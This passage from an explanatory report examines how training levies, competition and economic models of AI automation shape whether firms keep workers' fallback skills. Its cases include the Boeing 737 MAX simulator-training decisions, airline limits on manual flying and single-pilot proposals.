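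A training levy takes the second approach. It charges employers whether or not they train workers and returns money to those that do, so a firm that hires workers trained by other firms still contributes. British construction firms above a minimum size pay 0.35% of their payroll, plus 1.25% of what they pay certain subcontractors. A firm with a £2 million payroll and no such subcontractors pays £7,000 a year and can claim grants for apprenticeships and other approved training.

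Employers can recover what they pay in a levy by relabelling training they already provide. The UK's Apprenticeship Levy, introduced in April 2017, charged large employers 0.5% of payroll above £3 million. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that some of them had replaced existing professional programmes, such as graduate training in accountancy, with apprenticeships. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell from about 495,000 in the 2016–17 academic year to 376,000 in 2017–18, the levy's first full year. The government changed other apprenticeship rules at the same time, so the fall doesn't prove that the levy reduced training. But there was no sign of an increase, and because of relabelling, even a rise would have overstated the amount of new training.

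Airlines have had to contribute to a training fund through the levy but have still left most trainee pilots to pay for their own training, so for pilots the levy has been closer to a plain payroll tax. In its *2024 Manifesto* (2024), the trade association Airlines UK asked the government to let levy funds be used for trainees' courses. An apprenticeship for co-pilots existed, but Personnel Today, summarising the Department for Transport's study, reported that no airline or training provider was using it. One airline told the researchers that the rule against apprentices paying for any of their own training was an obstacle.

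### When customers pay

An employer that bears a training cost may be able to pass it on to customers, depending on whether its competitors face the same cost. A standard textbook model of competition gives a rough idea of how much. Each of *n* firms decides how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. The resulting price is

*P* = (*a* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / (*n* + 1)

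where *a* is the price at which nobody would buy and each *c* is one firm's cost per customer. If every firm's cost rises by $1, the price rises by *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars. If only one firm's cost rises, the price rises by just 1/(*n* + 1) dollars, and that firm absorbs the rest.

The table applies this to the 27 cents per passenger from the practice budget.

| Competing airlines | Fare increase if all pay | Margin each airline loses | Fare increase if one pays | Margin that airline loses |
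|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 cents | 9 cents | 9 cents | 18 cents |
| 4 | 22 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 | 25 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents | 25 cents |

If only one of four airlines pays for the practice, it loses four times as much per passenger as it would if all four paid. It also loses passengers to the others, which can charge slightly more without spending anything. As competition gets stronger, airlines can pass on more of a cost they all share, but an airline that takes on a cost voluntarily can pass on less of it. An airline might therefore accept an industry-wide rule requiring practice that it would never adopt on its own, provided the rule actually applies to its rivals.

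Actual fares would respond more slowly than in the model. Carrying one more passenger on a scheduled flight requires no extra pilot training, so the cost affects fares mainly when airlines decide how many flights to offer. A shared rule also costs some airlines more than others. If one airline has to rent extra simulator time while its rivals fit the same exercises into existing sessions, it bears most of the difference in cost itself.

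Who bears the cost can also depend on contracts between companies. US regional airlines mostly fly on behalf of larger ones. GAO explains that under one common type of contract, the larger airline pays a fixed fee for the flights and covers increases in costs such as fuel. Under another, the regional airline receives a share of the fare and carries the risk itself. A rise in training costs could therefore reduce the larger airline's profits under the first contract and the regional airline's under the second, even if the regional airline paid for the simulator in both cases.

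### Upkeep after qualification

Most of these subsidies help people enter a profession and do little to keep them in practice afterwards. The British proposals for student loans and tax relief are for people training for a licence. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FAA gave five recipients workforce grants totalling $2.02 million, most of it for maintenance workers. In calculating its direct payments, Medicare counts a resident in full for the years needed to qualify in a first specialty, up to five, and as half a resident after that. These payments do not cover a senior surgeon who wants to keep practising an operation that a machine now usually does.

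Airlines generally pay for the refresher training that regulators require. This is compatible with Becker's argument that employers won't pay for skills workers can take to a rival, because the benefit of practising engine failures fades and the qualification soon expires, leaving the pilot little to take. The airline also needs the training immediately, because it can't legally schedule a pilot whose training is out of date. Required practice is therefore closer to a running cost, like fuel, than to an investment that a competitor could gain by hiring the pilot.

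The law does not stop airlines from cutting practice beyond the legal minimum. In Becker's account, workers would pay for this practice themselves if other employers rewarded the skill with higher wages. But an airline hiring a pilot cannot easily tell how well the pilot would cope with false airspeed readings. If being better at taking over from automation doesn't raise pilots' wages, they have little financial reason to pay for the extra practice.

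Acemoglu and Pischke's reasoning may not solve this problem. An employer that doesn't have to pay more for a skill keeps the whole benefit of it, but that benefit may be small because others may bear much of the cost of an accident. Unless a regulator or insurer demands the extra practice, it can go unfunded even when it is worth more than it costs. Workers who choose employers partly for the skills a job will give them could change this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of firms using AI.

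Employers can also shift the cost of maintaining skills to workers by changing the contracts they offer. In *UGent 2.0*, a study of European aircrew, Jorens and Valcke (2025) warn that agency work, self-employment and similar arrangements can limit access to good simulators, remedial training and coaching, and shift the cost to the crew. They draw on their research group's 2015 study and do not estimate how many pilots are affected. A self-employed pilot who has to rent a simulator at £225 an hour has a strong reason to do only the training the licence requires.

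## How much fallback skill a firm keeps as its automation improves

Employers mostly decide how much practice workers get beyond the legal minimum, and they may decide differently as automation improves. Several economic models from 2026 describe this decision, and in all of them a firm can knowingly let fallback skill decline because it values the output it gains now more than the skill it will lack later.

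### Output now or skill later

In the two-period model by Singh and colleagues, a firm chooses engagement, which is the share of the workflow it routes through a person instead of leaving it to the AI. The model has four main quantities:

- *α* is the AI's capability, the share of a standard workload it completes correctly when it works.
- *π* is the probability that the AI fails, so its reliability is 1 − *π*.
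- *s* is the worker's skill, the share of the same workload the worker would complete correctly alone.
- *h* is engagement, from 0 if the AI works alone to 1 if the whole workflow goes through the worker.

The model concentrates on workers who are less productive than a working AI. Involving such a worker lowers output while the AI works. As a fraction of the full workload, the expected loss is

*δ*(1 − *π*)(*α* − *s*)*h*

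where *δ* measures how much the worker's involvement changes the result. In the paper's main example, the AI completes half the workload when it works and fails 45% of the time, and *δ* is 0.05. Fully engaging a worker who could complete 30% of the workload alone then costs 0.55% of the workload, or about 1.3% of the firm's expected output.

In return, the firm gets a more skilled worker in the second period. The worker's skill becomes

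*s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

where *γ* is the rate at which people lose skill while the AI does the work, and *φ* is the rate at which engaged people learn. Skill holds steady when the part in square brackets is zero, which requires

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

This takes more engagement when failures are rarer. The table uses the paper's values of 0.3 for *γ* and 0.5 for *φ*. Its last column shows how much of the gap between worker and AI the firm could close in one period by engaging the worker fully.

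| How often the AI fails | Engagement that holds skill steady | Share of the gap closed at full engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 12% |
| 20% | 75% | 8% |
| 10% | 86% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 92% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% |

A firm whose AI failed 1% of the time would have to route almost all its work through people to keep their skill from declining, which would defeat most of the purpose of automating. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applied the same formula to several occupations. He calculated that the share of work routed through people would have to be 75% for software developers, assuming their AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiologists, assuming 10%. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, chose these inputs as illustrations and did not estimate them.

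The result depends on the model's assumption that workers learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, and learn nothing from one that never fails. If they learned just by working alongside a functioning AI, keeping their skill steady would take 37.5% engagement, no matter how rarely the AI failed.

Deliberate manual practice also lets people learn without waiting for the automation to fail. A pilot who switches off the autopilot to practise gets the same practice whether the autopilot fails once a year or once a century. Singh and colleagues list AI-free work as one way to raise engagement, but in their equation what people learn from it still depends on the AI's failure rate. The 98% figure is therefore more plausible for a firm that relies on real failures to keep people in practice than for an airline that can book a simulator.

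### When a firm stops investing

The second period is the last, so the firm has no reason to build skill then and leaves all the work to the AI unless the AI fails. Any investment in skill must therefore happen in the first period. Let *λR* be the revenue from a full workload, with subscripts 1 and 2 marking the two periods. Each unit of engagement in the first period costs the firm *λRδ*(1 − *π*₁)(*α*₁ − *s*₁) in revenue and adds (1 − *π*₁)(*φπ*₁ + *γ*)(*α*₁ − *s*₁) to the worker's later skill.

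A unit of later skill earns the firm *λRπ*₂, because the firm uses it only when the AI fails. It also raises the worker's wage, by *W*′. If *β* is the value today of a dollar in the second period, and the terms common to both sides cancel, engagement pays only when

*β*(*φπ*₁ + *γ*)(*λRπ*₂ − *W*′) > *λRδ*

Even if extra skill did not raise wages at all, this would require

*π*₂ > *δ*/[*β*(*φπ*₁ + *γ*)]

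In the paper's example, *δ* = 0.05, *β* = 0.95 and *π*₁ = 0.45, so the right-hand side is 0.05/(0.95 × 0.525), or about 10%. A firm invests nothing in fallback skill if it expects its AI to fail less often than this cutoff in the second period. If the AI already fails that rarely in the first period, engaged workers learn less, and the cutoff rises to about 14%.

The firm would actually stop investing sooner, because skill raises wages in the model. With the paper's wage schedule, it invests in none of the workers the model covers once expected failures fall to about 31%. At the paper's value of 35%, with the AI completing 0.6 of the workload, the firm aims for a second-period skill of only about 0.25. It fully engages workers whose skill is below 0.22 and doesn't engage those above 0.29 at all.

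These cutoffs are very sensitive to *δ*, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 in the paper's examples. At 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the cutoff would be about 100% and the firm would never invest. The direction of the effect is more certain than the percentages. A firm that values skill only as insurance against failures has less reason to pay for it as failures become rarer. A more capable AI doesn't change this motive, since the AI's capability doesn't matter while it is down.

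### When workers can change jobs

So far the worker has had no other firm to work for. Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers through the skill that workers gain on the job.

If workers care little about what a job will teach them, competition reduces investment, as Becker's argument about general training would suggest. Each firm invests no more than it would if its workers couldn't leave, and usually less. If workers care a lot about learning, firms can use engagement to recruit them. A firm may then engage workers even in the last period, when it has no further use for their skill as a fallback.

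Competition can also change who gets the practice. A firm that wants only a fallback gives practice mainly to its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. A firm that wants to recruit may instead favor the most skilled workers below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly, and they gain the most from learning more because wages rise faster at higher skill levels.

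The two firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example, one firm engages its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other doesn't engage them at all and earns 7.732. The second firm earns more because both later hire from the same pool of workers, but only the first has paid to train them. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it is far less reliable than the systems that make fallback skill hard to maintain.

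The recruiting motive may be weaker in reality than in the model. Employers in the model can see how skilled a worker is without AI, which airlines, for example, can't easily do. The wage for each level of skill in the model also stays the same as the AI improves. If employers needed the skill less often, they would probably pay less for it, and workers would have less reason to choose jobs that build it.

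### Better automated checking and weaker human checking

Many people who work with automation are employed to check its output. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker. Their skill adds to what the checker finds, so it is useful all the time, unlike the skill of someone who only takes over when the automation fails.

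Suppose the staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work. In the paper's numerical example, the share of errors they detect is then

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

where *K* is their checking skill, *G* is the information from the automated checker and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.25 is the evidence that people without special training could use. When the checker fails, *G* falls to zero.

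Raising *K* from 1 to 2 increases detection by 14 percentage points with no automated checker, 9 points with the weakest of the paper's three checkers, and only 0.2 points with the best. An organisation therefore gains less from skilled staff on an ordinary day as its checker improves.

Staff in the example lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practise or train. The checker is down 20% of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost. The table shows the result after a long spell without an outage.

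| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation gives its staff no routine practice and little training. When the checker fails, they catch only slightly more than the 12.6% of errors that untrained people would.

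This is still a sensible choice under the model's assumptions. Over a long series of working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. But the calculation assumes that errors are equally common at all times. If a software change both disabled the checker and introduced new errors, an organisation that had planned for the average error rate would have kept too little skill.

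Better automated checkers can make human skill more valuable instead of replacing it, because some produce results that only an expert can interpret. In this model, skill and automated checking can also reinforce each other when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and would otherwise miss most errors.

A competence mandate could require the organisation to keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the weakest and middle checkers, the organisation already keeps enough, so the mandate would add no cost. With the best checker, the mandate would raise the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. That is still a third less than the cost of 1.203 with the middle checker, and the organisation would keep almost four-fifths of what it saves by upgrading from the middle checker to the best.

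### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might instead plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Although training takes effect after only one period in the example above, the organisation with the best checker still needs several periods to recover most of its ability to detect errors. Retraining cannot undo the harm from any errors it misses in the meantime.

The longer training takes to help, the more skill a team needs at the start. Gan and Gan describe a team that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and gets no benefit from new training for four periods. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or higher throughout, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. If training took eight periods to help, the team would need to start at about 2.1.

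The team needs a smaller reserve if other trainees are about to finish, if manual work during the outage restores skill quickly, or if a second checker is available. It may also be able to stop work until the checker is back, as Bainbridge recommended wherever stopping causes little loss. It could also accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker let its staff flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. This would create a lot of extra work, but the organisation could make the change immediately.

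### The augmentation trap

Skill can also decline so far that a firm's ordinary output suffers. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a worker whose skill gradually moves towards a level that depends on how much work they do without AI. For example, someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their potential skill. Output rises as soon as the worker adopts AI, but the loss of skill takes years to show.

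In Caosun and Aral's model, a fully informed worker may choose to use AI even though it will eventually make them less productive than they were before, an outcome they call steady-state loss. The choice can make sense because the early gains can outweigh the later losses. They reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker is worse off over a whole career than if AI had never arrived. In their model, the trap can occur if a manager with a shorter planning horizon makes the choice, or if skill has value to the worker that the firm ignores, but not if workers choose for themselves and care only about their output.

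In a worked example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential instead of 86%.

If the parameter for diminishing returns is 1, the value that reproduces those figures, the model's equations imply that output under the manager's policy rises by about 24% at first and eventually settles about 6% below where it started. Discounted at the worker's rate of 10% a year, the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses, leaving the worker about 0.7% better off than without AI. The manager's short horizon alone therefore doesn't quite create a trap in this case. But if each unit of skill were worth an extra 4% to the worker outside the job, for instance in finding another one, the worker would be worse off overall.

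If the worker gave up AI, they would take 2.3 years to recover half of the skill they had lost, at the rate of learning the example assumes.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. When the firm automates junior work in 2026, it saves money immediately, but output doesn't suffer until 2032, when the firm no longer has enough senior people. The loss of output reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The manager who chose to automate might have left long before anyone noticed a problem. These dates depend on how fast AI systems absorb the knowledge of senior staff, which Catrinescu had no measurements of.

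### Assumptions without data

None of these models uses measured rates of skill loss. Gan and Gan describe their parameters as "illustrative, not estimated", and the learning and erosion rates in the other models are also assumptions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies the Polish colonoscopy study, which is observational and contested, as the main field evidence that AI erodes skill. The rest of the evidence is an analogy with aviation and some small or correlational findings. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish study can't supply the rates the models need, because it doesn't show how skill changes with the amount of practice.

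Some of the models also predict skill loss because they assume it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that using AI always reduces skill in their model, which rules out tools that teach people as they work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI assistance as a perfect substitute for human effort, so more assistance automatically means less skill, though productivity falls only under further conditions. Workers may also gain skills, such as designing systems or judging AI output, that partly offset the loss.

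The model of the two competing firms assumes, more optimistically, that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they use it. This leaves out experts like the airline pilots in Casner's study, who had once navigated well without a computer.

Firms could collect some of the missing data by periodically testing people without AI and recording how much they had practised between tests. To test how well people check work, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound material. By their calculation, a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half of errors from one that catches 90%, but it would be too imprecise to detect a decline over one period. A firm could therefore check fairly cheaply whether its staff are good enough now, but would need larger or repeated tests to measure how fast their skills are declining.

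### When others bear the harm

A firm can keep little fallback skill without harming anyone else. The organisation with the best checker bears all the harm from its errors and still keeps no routine practice. If errors are equally common at all times, that choice is also best for society. A firm's choice differs from what is best for society when other people bear some of the harm or would benefit from the skill.

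With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps a skill level of 2.46 and detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails. If it bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps 0.57 and detects 23%. If it bears less than about 3.4%, it never invests in skill. The requirement to detect half of all errors would cost nothing to the organisation that bears all the harm, but it would cost the one that bears 30% 0.117 per period, which would give that organisation a reason to resist or evade the rule.

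The investment condition for the two-period model has a similar gap. The firm stops investing in skill when expected failures fall to about 31%, partly because more skilled workers cost more to employ. But the higher wage is an equal gain to the worker, so for the firm and worker together, investment is worthwhile until expected failures fall to about 10%, even without counting the skill's value to the worker after the second period. Between 10% and 31%, the firm lets skill decline although keeping it would be worth more to the two together than it costs.

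Harm to outsiders widens the gap. Suppose every task left undone during a failure does other people harm worth nine times the revenue it would have earned, while slightly lower output at other times harms nobody else. Fallback skill is then worth ten times as much to society as the revenue it protects, so society's cutoff, the failure rate below which it would want the firm to stop investing in that skill, falls from 10% to 1%. An AI that fails 5% of the time would be well below the firm's cutoff but well above society's. Penalties could make the firm count more of this harm.

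Caosun and Aral point out that if many firms let the same skill decline, the whole economy loses expertise, including the experienced people who would have taught the next generation. No single firm has an incentive to prevent this. Their model covers only one firm and one worker, so it can't show whether a shortage would raise the remaining experts' pay enough to correct the problem.

Customers can't tell from the AI's output how much fallback skill a firm has. Bauer suggests that a firm could show its skill by promising compensation if something goes wrong, since the promise costs less for a firm whose staff can recover from a failure. But the law limits the size of such promises, and a firm may not be able to afford a large enough one. Bauer examined ten combinations of occupation and country, covering Britain and the United States, and found that a large enough promise was possible in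 only two, British software development and British auditing.

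## How airlines and aircraft makers have limited pilot training

Outsiders seldom see how a company weighs the cost of training people against a failure that may never come, but in Boeing's case they can. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Many of those records concern Boeing's long effort to keep pilot training for the new aircraft short and free of simulator sessions.

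### The 737 MAX

The MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of the existing 737 that competed with Airbus's A320neo. At a hearing with Boeing's chief executive, Peter DeFazio, who led the investigation, said the project began when a major customer phoned Boeing to say it would buy the Airbus, which burned less fuel and wouldn't require the customer's pilots to retrain (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019).

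Boeing therefore wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course. The project's chief engineer told the committee's Democratic staff that avoiding a simulator requirement "was a design objective", according to their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of training, and the FAA eventually approved a course that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

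In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably, for any reason. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the training costs beyond ten hours. The committee's staff calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That figure appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. It also assumes that a simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million payments, although pilots might still have been able to fly the two models interchangeably after completing the simulator training.

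The training itself would have cost far less. Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots in January 2020, and a three-hour session for each, in pairs, would have taken 15,000 simulator hours. At the prices in the practice budget above, the sessions would have cost about $13.5 million, including instructors and pilots' time. But Southwest had only three MAX simulators, so the sessions would have filled all three for almost 11 months. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots and would have needed more than a year. For these airlines, the largest cost of a simulator requirement would have come from the delay in getting aircraft into service.

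The goal also affected the aircraft's design. Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates the aircraft's speed from other data as a check on the usual sensors. The House committee's staff found that it did so partly to save money and partly because the feature might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The system might have made the pilots' job easier, since false airspeed readings confused the crew of flight 447 and 15 of the 16 pilots in Casner's study.

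Training costs also influenced how Boeing presented MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to an email about a 2013 meeting of Boeing employees, emphasising the software's novelty might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about that test. False sensor readings later triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

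Some FAA staff had resisted Boeing's plan. In May 2015, the group responsible for setting the training requirements listed six new systems that might require more than a computer course. It did not list MCAS, which Boeing had described as an addition to an existing system. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016, but the group did not learn of the change until after the first crash. In August 2016, the group approved training without a simulator, believing that Boeing had resolved its concerns.

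An airline can train its pilots beyond the regulator's minimum, and at least one Boeing customer considered doing so. In June 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told the airline that he saw nothing to gain from a three-hour simulator session because the procedures were essentially the same. According to the House committee's staff, he talked the airline out of the session. In a message the same month, he complained that Lion Air might need a simulator. That December, after another such conversation, he wrote that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

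In January 2020, while regulators still had the MAX grounded, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The New York Times reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not used the right procedures in emergencies.

Boeing's managers denied that they had put money before safety. The former head of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that a pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and shouldn't have to keep remembering which one he was in. The chief engineer also called commonality a safety matter and described the cost of the extra training as minor. Similar controls do reduce the chance of confusion, and the sessions would have been cheap compared with the aircraft. But neither argument explains why Boeing discouraged an airline that wanted to give its pilots more training, and similarity between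 the models doesn't help pilots with a system that only the new one has.

It is also unclear whether a simulator session would have prevented the crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots didn't need to know MCAS existed, so a session based on its account of how the 737 MAX differed from earlier 737s might have left MCAS out. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, told the committee that pilots should have practised recovering from MCAS failures specifically.

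The MAX case shows how competition can reduce training even when regulators set the minimum, although it concerned training for a new model rather than the decline of old skills. The airlines buying the plane would have to pay for any extra training, so Boeing had a reason to argue for a low minimum and then to discourage them from exceeding it. Boeing later put its own bill for the crashes at $19 billion, so the prospect of escaping the cost of an accident doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Its managers seem to have badly underestimated the chance of an accident.

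### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

The cheapest manual practice for skills pilots already have is to switch off the autopilot on a normal flight and fly the approach by hand. This needs no simulator, instructor or spare crew, but many airlines still restrict it.

In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, only 36% of pilots said that their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. The other 64% were not necessarily banned from flying manually, since a policy that allows it only in good weather or quiet airspace is also a restriction. *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* (Thomas, 2021) also reports that 92% of the pilots surveyed wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

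A more recent survey covered airlines instead of pilots. Sunjoo Advani, an aviation training consultant working with Kathy Abbott of the FAA, presented it, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) summarises the results. Heads of training and chief pilots answered for about 23 airlines. About 30% said they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Only 17% of the airlines confined manual-flying training to the simulator, and every European airline in the survey said it also used passenger flights. But according to one comment from the survey, many airlines discourage or even prohibit practising on them.

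The sample was small, and managers had a reason to describe their own training favourably. The European airlines all said they knew how proficient their pilots were, but Advani questioned this. Some said their safety departments monitored proficiency, which he thought should be the training department's job.

An airline can also discourage hand-flying practice that its manuals permit, through the way it treats flight data. Airlines use flight-data monitoring, which records each flight and flags any departure from set limits, such as an approach that is too fast. A pilot flying by hand is more likely to cross one of those limits than the autopilot is. Halldale reports that many pilots fear being flagged, and that less experienced pilots practise less than their senior colleagues. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on avoids having to explain a flagged flight soon afterwards, while any loss of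 skill may not matter for years.

Advani also described signs that handling skills are declining. At one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after switching off the autopilot on approach. A senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level in a backup mode that gives the pilot much less computer help. These observations don't fit well with Casner's study, in which pilots' handling had held up, but the two may not be comparable, since the backup mode changes how the aircraft responds and few pilots ever use it. There are also no earlier data from the same pilots to show whether their handling has got worse.

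Airlines have reasonable grounds for restricting manual flying on passenger flights. The autopilot usually flies more precisely, and pilots can make mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone. Hand-flying also takes up both pilots' attention, which matters in bad weather or near a busy airport. IATA itself warned that poor manual technique can lead to hard landings and unstable approaches. And if Casner was right that navigation and fault diagnosis skills fade faster than steering, routine hand-flying on a clear day mostly exercises steering, which needs the least practice.

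But these arguments justify choosing when to practise, not banning practice. Mistakes in a simulator have no real consequences, and Advani argued that simulators don't reproduce real traffic, fatigue or surprise well enough to build confidence. The FAA advises airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious and recommends that pilots assess the risk first. Neither agency's advice sets a minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights. Advani was wary of setting one, saying that mandatory requirements don't always improve results. In Ewing's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*, an officer of the main US pilots' union called on pilots to keep up their manual flying throughout their careers.

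A former Airbus training captain told Thomas that Cathay Pacific and Singapore Airlines would often double the required training hours, while other airlines thought even basic Airbus training was too expensive. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns training in general, not a requirement to fly by hand on passenger flights. Still, it suggests that competition doesn't push every airline down to the legal minimum.

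By contrast, three captains from the Royal Aeronautical Society's flight operations group wrote in a 2021 paper that senior managers at some airlines see the industry's low accident rate as proof of low risk, and treat training beyond the regulator's and manufacturer's requirements as an unnecessary expense. The captains drew on long experience and did not count how many airlines this applies to. This reasoning matches the economic models, in which a firm has less reason to pay for fallback skill as failures become rarer.

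### Relief during the pandemic

Regulators have sometimes relaxed the minimum amount of recent practice they require of airline pilots, such as three landings in 90 days. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, many pilots couldn't get those landings on normal flights. They could make them up in an approved simulator, but thousands of pilots needed simulators at once, and travel restrictions made them harder to reach. Regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere temporarily extended some deadlines for recent flying and recurrent training.

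This relief was temporary and open to competing airlines on similar terms, so it did not start a race to cut training. But an airline that kept to the normal schedule paid for practice that its rivals could postpone, at a time when none of them had much revenue. John Leahy, one of the Royal Aeronautical Society captains, told Thomas that the pause was probably the last chance for a major correction to pilot training.

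### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have also proposed reducing the number of pilots. Very long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take turns sleeping during the cruise, leaving one alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours at a time.

Suppose an airline employs 300 pilots to fly long routes in crews of three. With crews of two, it would need only 200 pilots and would save $15 million a year at the $150,000 per pilot assumed earlier. Each remaining pilot would get more practice at landing, since two people would share the landings instead of three. But while one pilot rested, there would no longer be a second one awake and ready to take over.

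EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on two simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and reviews of earlier research. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several reasons:

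- **A pilot who falls ill.** In an earlier simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no equipment that could detect the same range of problems as reliably.
- **Waking up.** People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what has happened and put on an oxygen mask.
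- **Fatigue.** In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Unchecked mistakes.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the error only after the second pilot had returned and they had gone through the decision together.

Even a visit to the toilet is a problem, because the pilot at the controls can't leave until the other one is fully awake.

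The research does not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could test how well these would replace a second pilot. In the sleep experiment, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, although the sample was small and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. But manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two, and without that evidence the existing rule stayed in force.

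Rutten and colleagues also expected little financial benefit under present rules. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, while European limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. The savings in the example above would probably depend on regulators also allowing two pilots to work the longer shifts that now require a third.

EASA decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend the change, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Dubois suggested in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's automation projects might remain at the research stage for years without regulators' support.

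The proposal has still not been dropped. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined pilots' unions in a campaign against it. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* attributes the plans to manufacturers, with support from some airlines. Unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but the European research supports their main safety objections. Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with one pilot. The FAA did so for some Cessna Citation business jets in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance" with its earlier rules, as Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. Those jets are much smaller than airliners, and the case is weak evidence about the safety of long-haul flights.

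### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

If financial pressure leads airlines to cut training and other safety spending, less profitable airlines might have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model for the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year is

*D* × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*M* + …)

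where *D* is the number of flights in thousands and *M* is the airline's operating margin in the previous year. The remaining terms adjust for the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that are international, and whether it is an Alaskan airline. Using the previous year's margin avoids the problem that an accident can itself reduce profits.

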